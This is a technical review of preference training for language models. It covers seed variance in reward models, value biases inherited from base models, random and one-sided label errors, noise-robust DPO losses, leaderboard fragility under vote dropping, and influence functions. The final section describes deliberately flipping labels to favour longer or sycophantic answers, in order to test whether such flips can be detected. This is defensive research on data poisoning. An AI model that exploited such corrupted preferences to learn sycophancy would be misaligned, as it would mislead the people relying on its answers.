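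Melikidze and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same data had a standard deviation of 0.011 in their average score on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. The standard deviation was 0.036 on the test's safety questions and 0.072 on its "Ties" questions, which involve similar answers. Most of the variation on Ties came from the random seed, since it fell to 0.008 when the seed was fixed. The average varied less than these subsets because changes in the six subsets partly offset one another. If the subsets had varied independently by the observed amounts, the average would have had a standard deviation of 0.016 instead of 0.011.

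One explanation fits all three studies. Ordinary test comparisons resemble the training data, and many have a clear winner, so a modest change in scores rarely alters the ranking. Such changes matter more when two responses are nearly tied, when the task is to pick the best of many candidates, and when a policy in training produces unfamiliar responses.

Models trained with different seeds can also share errors. In the dialogue data of Eisenstein and colleagues, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up roughly half of the policy's responses under three of the five reward models, and also under the average of all five. Low variation between seeds therefore doesn't prove that the preference labels support a behaviour.

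### What the base model contributes

A reward model is trained from an existing language model, called its base model, and may keep some of that model's tendencies. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten leading public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family.

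The researchers wrote 54 prompts that ask for a one-word answer, half variants of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half about the worst thing. They ranked each reward model's scores for words from two lists that psychologists compiled. One list covers agency, meaning individual goals and achievement, and communion, meaning relationships with others. The other covers five moral values: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

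Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" higher as the greatest thing than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models favoured communion words such as "love". The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values rather than a tendency to score certain words highly. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring words for the greatest thing included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

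The results for moral values were less consistent. For the greatest thing, Llama-based models favoured authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference for care clearly reversed for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went in the same direction in both cases, so they may partly reflect a general tendency to score certain words highly.

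Public reward models also differ in their training data, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the base models. They found it in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to agency and communion words, both before and after instruction tuning. They also calculated the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. This reward is a multiple of the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, according to the formula for the optimal policy. When they weighted it by how likely the models are to produce each word, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest except for a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes.

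Finally, they trained their own reward models on the two bases, with identical data and settings. On a dataset of 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the bases was widest at the start of training and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. They also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The choice of dataset made little difference, and the gap narrowed substantially only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and the gap between it and Llama remained even with 106,000 comparisons.

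Another team's reward models still showed a large gap between those built on Gemma and those built on Llama after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. But the training included a term to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and this may also have preserved its values. The result therefore doesn't show how much data ordinary reward-model training would need to close the gap.

Christian and colleagues used fixed seeds, so seed variation could account for part of any single gap in their own runs. It probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, which recurs across datasets and in public models from several developers. A more serious limitation is that one-word answers about the best and worst things are very different from ordinary conversations.

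### Where the comparisons say little

In Bayesian terms, the base model acts as a prior for the reward. Suppose that before training, the gap between two responses' scores has a normal prior with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\tau^2$. If the relevant comparisons alone would give a gap of $\hat\delta$, and their loss has curvature $I$, the posterior mean is approximately

$$\frac{\mu_0/\tau^2 + I\,\hat\delta}{1/\tau^2 + I}$$

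After training, a fraction $1/(1+\tau^2 I)$ of the difference in starting points remains, where $I$ is the curvature. Near an even split, $n$ comparisons give a curvature of about $n/4$. With $\tau = 1$, two base models that start 2 points apart would still be 2 points apart after training with no relevant comparisons, 1 point apart with four, and 0.08 points apart with a hundred.

Only comparisons that bear on this gap count towards $n$. A dataset of 77,000 ordinary requests may contain very few that indicate whether freedom is better than love, so the starting point can still determine which one the model prefers. A regulariser that preserves the base model's abilities works like a smaller $\tau$, so it takes more data to outweigh the starting point.

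Gradient descent preserves starting points in a similar way, although it does not compute a posterior. Near a minimum where the loss is roughly quadratic, training for time $t$ shrinks the distance from the best fit in each direction to a fraction $e^{-ht}$ of its initial value, where $h$ is the curvature in that direction. If moving in a direction barely changes the loss on the comparisons, $h$ is close to zero and the parameters stay near their starting values along that direction. Changing the base model shifts the distribution of starting points, while changing the seed only draws another point from it.

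Changes to the data also have larger effects when few comparisons are relevant. In the example above, reversing one label moves the gap by about 0.5 points with four relevant comparisons and by 0.04 with a hundred. The behaviours most sensitive to a few altered labels therefore tend to vary most between seeds, which makes the effect of the labels hard to isolate.

### How many runs and base models

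Suppose a researcher trains $n$ models on the original data and $n$ on altered data, each with its own seed. If the standard deviation between seeds is $\sigma$, a standard calculation gives the number needed to detect a true difference of $\Delta$ as

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

This allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Applying it to the variation that Melikidze and colleagues measured gives very different requirements for different outcomes:

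| Measure | Standard deviation | Runs per dataset to detect 0.05 | Runs per dataset to detect 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, benchmark average | 0.003 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward model, average | 0.011 | 1 | 5 |
| Reward model, safety | 0.036 | 9 | 51 |
| Reward model, Ties | 0.072 | 33 | 204 |

Even where the formula gives 1, a researcher needs several runs to estimate $\sigma$. With five runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the required number of runs could be about eight times the number calculated from that estimate. Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference of 0.02 in the reward-model average as significant, but two single runs on identical data would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

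Run-to-run variation measured in one setup is a poor substitute for measuring it in another. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the standard deviation between reinforcement learning runs is about 5 percentage points, so detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99 runs per configuration. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, the number of runs needed ranges from 1 to 94 depending on the metric. Safety scores can also vary widely. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), harmfulness scores for a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same ordinary instructions ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

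Two runs can also agree by luck. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes training a model to reason in Greek, using supervised examples rather than preferences. Three seeds gave benchmark scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider range than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. If they had run only the first and third seeds, they would have seen a difference of 0.2 points.

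Comparing runs that share a seed can reduce the number of runs needed, if the seed affects both runs similarly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compares scores before and after DPO within each of five seeds and finds an average gain of 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010. A single seed is not enough, even if repeating it gives nearly the same result. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated one seed five times, their reward models gained an average of 0.546 on safety questions, with a standard deviation of 0.006, but the average gain across five different seeds was 0.453.

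A study that finds no difference after altering the data may only have had too few runs to detect one. To claim that the alteration had no effect, researchers should use equivalence testing, which means stating in advance how large a difference would matter and then showing that the confidence interval excludes differences of that size.

Repeating the experiment with more seeds cannot show whether the effect would occur with another base model, and the choice of base model can account for most of the variation between runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) analyses 25 separately pretrained copies of BERT, an older language model, each fine-tuned with several seeds. On each of three tasks, the variance among runs with the same fine-tuning seed was within 20% of the variance across all 125 runs.

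The number of base models needed depends on the question, but the odds of chance agreement give a rough guide. If a change in the data were equally likely to raise or lower a trait in each model family, independently of the others, the trait would move in the same direction in all of three families a quarter of the time. It takes six families to bring that chance below 5%. An experiment on one base model can still establish an effect for that model, given enough seeds.

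## Random errors in the labels

Suppose random errors reverse every label with the same probability, the flip rate η. If careful annotators would prefer the blunt answer in a share $p$ of comparisons, the recorded share is

$$p' = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p$$

At a flip rate of 0.2, a share of 0.80 is recorded as 0.68. Subtracting one half from each side gives $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\eta)(p - \tfrac12)$. The errors multiply the majority's lead by $1-2\eta$, so the majority stays ahead as long as η is below one half. The table gives the recorded share at several flip rates, with the Bradley–Terry score gap in brackets.

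| True share | η = 0.1 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (0.41) | 58% (0.32) | 56% (0.24) | 52% (0.08) |
| 80% (1.39) | 74% (1.05) | 68% (0.75) | 56% (0.24) |
| 99% (4.60) | 89% (2.11) | 79% (1.35) | 60% (0.40) |

Random label flips shrink the reward gap between two answers most when the preference is strong. Even if everyone prefers the blunt answer, a share η of the labels will favour the other one, so the gap cannot exceed $\log((1-\eta)/\eta)$, which is 1.39 at a flip rate of η = 0.2.

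A smaller gap may barely change the policy. With an even reference model and β = 0.1, an ideally trained policy gives blunt answers 98% of the time when the preference for them is 60%. A flip rate of 0.2 lowers this to 92%, and a rate of 0.4 lowers it to 69%. Errors also make the data less informative. A flip rate of $\eta$ multiplies the lead by $1-2\eta$, so detecting it takes roughly $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many comparisons, or 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

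### One-sided errors

All of this assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. Suppose instead that annotators sometimes mistake flattery for helpfulness, and reverse 20% of the labels that should have favoured the blunt answer and none of the others. Only 12 of every 100 labels are then wrong, but a 60 to 40 preference for the blunt answer becomes 48 to 52, and the policy in the example gives the blunt answer only 31% of the time. If 12 of every 100 labels were reversed at random, the split would be about 58 to 42 and the policy would still give the blunt answer 96% of the time.

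If errors only flip labels from the majority choice to the minority one, they overturn a majority of $p$ once they affect more than a share $1 - 1/(2p)$ of the majority's labels. This threshold is 17% for a 60% majority and 37.5% for an 80% majority.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes wrong labels to lack of expertise, carelessness and social bias. Of these, only carelessness seems likely to produce random errors. An annotator who lacks the expertise to check medical claims, for example, will probably favour the more confident-sounding answer consistently.

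### What happens as errors increase

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of label errors on an older generation of models. They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on human comparisons and used its scores as the ground truth. A smaller T5, with 770 million parameters, wrote eight responses to each prompt, either summaries of Reddit posts or replies in a dialogue. They grouped the responses into pairs, labelled them with the large model's scores and corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels. They then trained the small model with DPO and counted how often the large model scored the small model's new responses above its old ones. They ran each setting with 5 to 10 seeds.

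When fewer than 30% of the labels were flipped, raising the flip rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of the labels wrong, the win rate stayed above one half, so training still helped. It fell below one half when the labels were completely random.

The flip-rate formula may explain why the losses accelerate. In this experiment the correct answer is certain, so the recorded share is $1-\eta$. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β is 0.5, the value Gao and colleagues used, the ideal policy would choose the better of two answers with odds of $((1-\eta)/\eta)^2$. The probability of choosing it is 99% at a flip rate of 10%, 94% at 20%, 84% at 30%, 69% at 40% and 50% at 50%. This probability is not a win rate, but it also falls faster as the flip rate rises.

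Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of error: uniform flips, flips that were more likely when two responses had similar scores, and flips caused by adding random noise to the scores. The three did similar harm at equal error rates. The comparison used win rate, which counts a narrow win as much as a wide one, so it may hide the smaller harm one might expect from mistakes about near ties.

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues reported similar experiments with newer models. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B on examples of preferred responses, then applied DPO to public dialogue and summarisation data with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels reversed. GPT-5 compared each model's answers with those it gave before DPO. On dialogue, the Llama model's win rate was 85.4% with no labels reversed, 80.4% with 20% reversed and 69.8% with 40% reversed. Across both models and both tasks, reversing the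 first 20% of labels lowered the win rate by 5.0 to 8.5 points, and reversing another 20% lowered it by a further 8.5 to 10.9 points.

Reward models followed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues had each one pick the best of 20 responses, and raising the share of added label flips from 20% to 40% always did more damage than raising it from 0 to 20%. When the Qwen reward model was trained on dialogue with 40% added flips, its picks won only 43.9% of comparisons, so they were worse than the model's ordinary answers.

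Adjusting the penalty strength, β, does not repair the damage. Gao and colleagues found that a larger β generally failed to help and sometimes hurt. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, tried a smaller β with 40% of labels reversed, and the model still performed worse than one trained on the original labels.

### Errors already in the data

Wang and colleagues point out that public preference datasets already contain errors, so "0% added" does not mean clean. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong and a researcher flips a random share $\eta$, the share of wrong labels becomes $e + \eta - 2e\eta$, because some flips correct existing errors. With $e$ at 25%, flipping 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels gives true error rates of 25%, 35% and 45%. The experiment would then start halfway to random labels, which have a 50% error rate, and could not measure the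 effect of error rates below 25%.

Estimates of $e$ depend on what counts as the right answer. Gao and colleagues collected published rates of disagreement between labels and a reference judgement: 19–37% for crowd workers on one set of conversations, 21–37% for reward models, and 15% to just over 41% for language models acting as judges. Some of that disagreement reflects different preferences rather than errors.

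Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a reward model to check the labels in five open DPO datasets, scoring both responses in every pair. In four of the datasets, its scores matched only 70–80% of the labels. Agreement was higher in the fifth, which contains only programming tasks, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot.

The remaining 20–30% include some correct labels, because the reward model makes mistakes too. If the labels and the reward model err independently, 75% agreement could mean that the labels are perfect and the reward model is wrong 25% of the time, or that each is wrong about 15% of the time.

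Djuhera and colleagues also dropped the pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the label. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the average score on 14 benchmarks by between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the dataset. But a model trained on the pooled datasets with only this filter scored 51.7, compared with 54.0 for one trained on the best single dataset unfiltered. Pooling also changed the mix of tasks, so the filter may have contributed little to the lower score. Most of the benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code, so they only indirectly measure whether the model behaves as annotators wanted.

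Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, went further and reversed the suspect labels. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dialogue dataset, then reversed the labels on the 25% of pairs where it scored the rejected response higher. They used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the original labels and another on the altered ones. The win rate over the model before DPO was 51.0% with the original labels and 55.7% with the altered ones. On summarisation data, reversing 20% of the labels raised the win rate from 59.4% to 60.2%. With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the second gain could easily be due to chance.

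Random flips at these rates should have made the model worse, but the reward model selected labels that conflicted with the pattern in the rest of the data. Xu and colleagues conclude that the swaps corrected more errors than they introduced. However, the swaps also made the dataset more uniform, and uniform labels may be easier to learn from even where the original label was right.

### Losses that allow for errors

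A developer can change the loss instead of cleaning the data. Let $h$ be the margin that DPO gives the recorded choice, which is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, and let $\ell(h) = -\log\sigma(h)$ be the ordinary DPO loss. If the label were flipped, the loss would be $\ell(-h)$. Let $\hat\eta$ be the developer's guess at the flip rate.

**Label smoothing** treats every label as partly wrong:

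$$(1-\hat\eta)\,\ell(h) + \hat\eta\,\ell(-h)$$

On a pair with a single label, smoothing limits the margin to $\log((1-\hat\eta)/\hat\eta)$. This prevents overfitting but does not undo the errors. With unlimited data, the best fit to a recorded share $p'$ is $\hat\eta + (1-2\hat\eta)p'$, which is the flip-rate formula applied a second time. If errors have reduced a true share of 80% to 68%, smoothing reduces it further to 61%.

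**Robust DPO** subtracts the second term instead of adding it. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that the flip rate is known, below one half and the same for every pair. Their loss is

$$\frac{(1-\hat\eta)\,\ell(h) - \hat\eta\,\ell(-h)}{1-2\hat\eta}$$

Suppose a pair has loss $\ell_+$ under its correct label and $\ell_-$ under the reversed label, and the recorded label is correct with probability $1-\eta$. If the guess of $\eta$ is right, the terms in $\ell_-$ cancel when the numerator is averaged over both cases, leaving $(1-\eta)^2\ell_+ - \eta^2\ell_+ = (1-2\eta)\ell_+$. Dividing by $1-2\eta$ then gives exactly the loss on clean data. In the example, this moves the best fit from 68% back to 80%.

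The correction is right only on average. On a pair with a wrong label, robust DPO moves the model further in the wrong direction than ordinary DPO does, and similar pairs with correct labels have to offset this. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as much data as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels. Overestimating the flip rate can also make the margin grow without limit, because the corrected share can exceed 100%. With a recorded share of 85% and a guess of 0.2, for example, it would be 108%.

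In a test of robust DPO, GPT-2-large was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true scores, and 40% of the labels were reversed. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as with ordinary DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. Smoothing did help when the same losses were used to train a reward model for PPO, raising the average from 0.78 to 0.87, but the robust loss raised it to 0.94.

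**Distributionally robust DPO**, from Wu and colleagues, needs no flip rate. It assumes only that a more reliable dataset lies within some Kullback–Leibler divergence of the recorded one, and it lets the weights of the pairs vary within that distance. The loss is

$$-\beta' \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\ell(h_i)/\beta'}\right)$$

In the gradient of this objective, each pair has a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell(h_i)/\beta'}$, or $\sigma(h_i)^{1/\beta'}$. With β′ = 1, a label that the model gives a probability of 0.9 has nine times the weight of one that it gives 0.1. When β′ is very large, the weights are nearly equal, as in ordinary DPO.

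This formula uses the most favourable weights, whereas robust optimisation usually assumes the least favourable ones. The formula therefore gives less weight to surprising labels, which include mistakes but also correct labels about things the model has not yet learned. The method is similar to the optimistic re-weighting of likelihoods in Bayesian statistics.

**Unbiased DPO**, from Wang and colleagues, uses the loss

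$$-\log \frac{e^{h} + a}{e^{h} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\hat\eta}{1-\hat\eta}$$

Apart from a constant, this is $-\log\big((1-\hat\eta)\sigma(h) + \hat\eta\,\sigma(-h)\big)$, the negative log of the probability that the flip-rate formula assigns to the recorded label. Its slope approaches zero for labels that are very improbable under the model, so these labels have little effect on training.

Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm if one response in each pair is certainly better. Without that assumption, an overestimate can distort the fit. If 80% of annotators truly prefer one answer and nobody makes a mistake, assuming a flip rate of 0.2 makes the best-fitting model predict that 100% prefer it, because the loss treats the other 20% of labels as errors.

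**RE-PO**, short for robust enhanced policy optimisation, estimates how reliable each annotator is. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that annotator $k$ gives the correct label with some fixed probability $\rho_k$. Training alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability that label $i$ is correct:

$$w_i = \frac{\rho_k\,\sigma(h_i)}{\rho_k\,\sigma(h_i) + (1-\rho_k)\,\sigma(-h_i)}$$

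The second trains the policy on $w_i\,\ell(h_i) + (1-w_i)\,\ell(-h_i)$ and resets $\rho_k$ to the average $w_i$ of that annotator's labels. For an annotator with a reliability of 0.9, a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.9. A label to which the model gives a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.32, so the loss puts more weight on the opposite label. With a single annotator of known reliability, this maximises the same likelihood as unbiased DPO.

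The method risks circularity because the model helps determine which annotators' labels to trust. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. But when they added known amounts of noise to the labels of one or two simulated annotators, the estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones.

AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare answers with a set of reference answers. On this benchmark, RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for a Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. These runs treated all labels as coming from one annotator. On a dataset with 227 identified human annotators, the gains were 3.0 and 4.4 points.

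The largest gain depends on well-chosen settings. The Mistral result of 35.5% used an initial reliability of 0.9 and a particular update speed. Seven runs that changed one of these settings had win rates between 30.1% and 33.4%. These are still above ordinary DPO, but by 1.6 to 4.9 points instead of 7.0.

### How well the corrections work

Wang and colleagues compared most of these losses under the same conditions, tuning the settings of each. The table gives the win rates for Llama-3.2-3B at three levels of added flips. It includes IPO, the loss with a finite target margin, which does not model errors.

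| Loss | Dialogue, 0% | 20% | 40% | Summaries, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Label smoothing | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Distributionally robust DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Unbiased DPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

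Label smoothing had almost no effect, as expected from its formula. The other corrections recovered much of the loss, and with 40% added flips they beat ordinary DPO by 12 to 27 points. Their ranking is less certain. IPO's win rate on dialogue rose by 3.7 points after 20% of the labels were flipped, which suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance.

On summaries with no added flips, IPO beat ordinary DPO by 14 points, as much as the losses designed for label errors did. Much of those losses' benefit may therefore come from not pushing margins to extremes on pairs with a single label, which would help even if every label were right.

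The gains also vary between setups. On a broader dataset with 8-billion-parameter models, distributionally robust DPO improved on ordinary DPO by less than half a point. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, robust DPO did slightly worse than ordinary DPO for Mistral and 3.5 points worse for Llama-3-8B.

### What averages leave out

Nearly all of this evidence consists of average win rates or average scores. In the film-review experiment, ordinary DPO with 40% of the labels flipped had an average score of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.32, which is what one would get if 88% of the reviews scored 1 and 12% scored 0. The errors seem to have given about one review in eight the wrong tone altogether, rather than making every review a little less positive.

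Random errors can do the most damage when preference training has to override the reference model's habits. Suppose that annotators prefer a refusal to dangerous instructions 99% of the time, but the reference model gives the instructions 90% of the time. At β = 1, an ideally trained policy refuses 92% of the time. With 20% of labels flipped at random, refusals are still preferred in 79% of the recorded comparisons, but the policy refuses only 30% of the time. If such requests make up one prompt in 200, this drop changes the average win rate by about 0.3 points.

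Random errors are also less likely to cancel out on rare subjects, which have fewer labels. If everyone agrees on the right answer and 40% of labels are flipped at random, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time with 101 labels but 32% of the time with five. A model can therefore learn the wrong preference on a subject with only a handful of comparisons, even when the dataset is large enough for random errors to cancel out overall.

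## Which individual comparisons matter most

Some comparisons affect the result much more than others, which the average effect of random errors hides. When 90 of 100 comparisons favour the blunt answer, dropping one of the ten that don't raises the Bradley–Terry gap by 0.105, while dropping one of the 90 that do lowers it by only 0.011. A few comparisons can therefore decide a result that appears to depend on thousands. Finding them by brute force would mean refitting the model once for every small subset that could be dropped. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, calculate that with 16,500 data points and one second per refit, trying every set of 16 would take over $10^{46}$ years.

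### Dropping the worst few

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, replace this search with derivatives. Their method, the approximate maximum influence perturbation (AMIP), applies to any conclusion that depends on the sign of a number $\phi$, such as the gap between two scores. Suppose $\phi$ is positive, and write $\phi(w)$ for its value when the data points have case weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$. The method looks for the largest fall in $\phi$ that an analyst could cause by dropping at most a share $\alpha$ of the data:

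1. Fit the model once with all weights at 1, and compute the derivative $\psi_n = \partial\phi/\partial w_n$ for every data point.
2. Treat $\phi$ as linear in the weights, so that dropping a set $S$ lowers it by about $\sum_{n \in S} \psi_n$.
3. Sort the data points by $\psi_n$ and take the largest $\alpha N$. Under the linear approximation, no other set of that size lowers $\phi$ further.
4. Refit the model without these points and see whether $\phi$ has become negative.

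An analyst can also estimate the smallest set that overturns the conclusion by moving down the sorted list until the predicted value of $\phi$ reaches zero. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) does this for studies of gene activity and notes that the approximation is most accurate for small sets.

With 60 blunt and 40 flattering choices, the gap is 0.405. Under the linear approximation, removing a blunt choice lowers the gap by 1/60, so reversing the preference should take 25 removals, but 21 are enough. After 21 removals, the approximation still puts bluntness ahead by 0.055, while a refit puts flattery ahead by 0.025.

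Broderick and colleagues found that removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse results from prominent economics papers. In a trial of small loans to over 16,500 households, dropping 15 households produced a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction.

A statistically significant preference can still depend on a small share of the comparisons, because significance measures only how easily chance could explain the result. Suppose annotators prefer the blunt answer in 50.5% of a million comparisons. That is ten standard errors above an even split, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Yet removing 10,001 of the blunt choices, about 1% of the data, would reverse the majority.

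### Two votes on a leaderboard

On the website Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry score to each model and ranks the models by score. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied AMIP to this leaderboard and several others in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026.

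To test whether the top $k$ models can change, the method pairs each model in the top $k$ with each model outside it, starting with the pair whose scores are closest. For each pair, it computes how much every vote affects the score gap, drops the set of votes whose removal should narrow the gap most, and refits all the scores. It stops at the first reversal. The dropped votes can involve any models, not just the two in the pair. For about 50,000 votes, the check takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

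| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes dropped to change the top model | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | Users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
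| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, two votes decided which of two versions of GPT-4 came first. In both, a user preferred a much lower-ranked model's answer to the runner-up's. In one case the user had asked how to package Python classes, and in the other for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, and it rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better both times.

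Upsets have a large effect because the ranking model gave them a low probability. But a loss to an equal opponent has a residual (the gap between the result and the predicted probability of a win) of one half, and no residual can exceed 1, so by this measure an upset counts at most twice as much as that loss. The near-tie at the top matters more. Removing every vote involving the second-placed model raised the number of votes needed to change the leader from two to 38. Removing the second to fifth models raised it to 63.

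MT-bench consists of 80 questions written to separate strong models from weak ones, and most of its human judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues think the expert judges and careful questions explain why its ranking is more stable than those of the crowdsourced sites. Expert judges can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking based on a language model's judgements was also far more stable. MT-bench also compares only six models, and its top model may have had a larger lead.

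Removing votes at random has a much smaller effect. Dropping a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes, about 575, left the leader unchanged in 77 of 100 trials, and on the other leaderboards the leader stayed first in every trial. A ranking that accounts for confidence intervals can still depend on a few votes. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking in which models share a place if their intervals overlap, and dropping 29 particular votes changed the group in first place.

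These results concern leaderboards, and the study did not train a language model on the altered votes. An arbitrarily small change in scores can change a ranking, whereas the penalty $\beta$ limits how far a small change in reward can move an ideally trained policy. Two Chatbot Arena votes could change which model ranked first because the leading models' scores were almost equal, so there is no reason to expect two comparisons in 57,000 to visibly affect a model's average behaviour.

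### Why a failed search proves little

Huang and colleagues ran the search on nine datasets, including basketball and tennis results. In all nine, it found a set of votes whose removal changed the leader, and a refit confirmed the change. A confirmed reversal is conclusive, since anyone can drop the same votes and repeat the calculation. But if the search finds nothing, such a set may still exist.

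One reason is masking, in which several data points hide one another's influence. For example, when a straight line is fitted to a shapeless cloud of points plus two nearly identical points far to the upper right, the pair pulls the line up towards itself. Dropping one changes little because the other still holds the line in place, but dropping both flattens it. AMIP gives both points low scores because a point's score is proportional to its distance from the fitted line, and the line passes close to them.

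Huang, Burt and colleagues found that AMIP and several more elaborate methods could miss small sets of data points whose removal changes a result, even in regressions with a single explanatory variable. Only a greedy method passed all their tests. It drops the most influential point, refits, recomputes every point's influence and repeats. On Chatbot Arena, dropping 1% of the votes this way would take about 575 refits. The leaderboard study did not use the greedy method, so dropping fewer than 92 votes might be enough to change the leader of MT-bench.

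Refitting a leaderboard takes seconds, so the effect of a planned change, such as excluding votes from suspicious accounts, can be computed without an approximation. AMIP is useful when nobody yet knows which votes to question. *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues, 2024) extends the check to Bayesian analyses that rely on random draws from the posterior, where every refit takes a lot of computation.

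### Influence functions for reward models

Retraining a large reward model takes far longer than refitting a leaderboard, so researchers rely more heavily on derivatives. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, measure the influence of a training comparison $d$ by its effect on the loss $L_{\text{val}}$ over a validation set, a separate group of comparisons with trusted labels:

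$$\mathcal{I}(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the loss on the training comparison $d$, and $H$ is again the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means that giving $d$ more weight would raise the validation loss, so the comparison is harmful as measured on the validation set.

The matrix $H$ is too large to invert directly. Min and colleagues trained only 42 million parameters, added to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but $H$ would still have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They used an approximation called DataInf, which replaces the inverse of $H$ with an average of simple inverses, one per comparison, so the calculation needs only dot products between gradients. They also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes in a way that roughly preserves those dot products. For 100,000 comparisons, compression took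 11 hours and the influence calculation another 92 seconds, compared with 29 hours for DataInf without compression.

Researchers tested whether influence scores could find biased labels by taking 15,000 comparisons from a public dialogue dataset and flipping 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a second version, they flipped 4.2% to favour sycophantic answers. A randomly chosen flipped label had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Other scoring methods reached about 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

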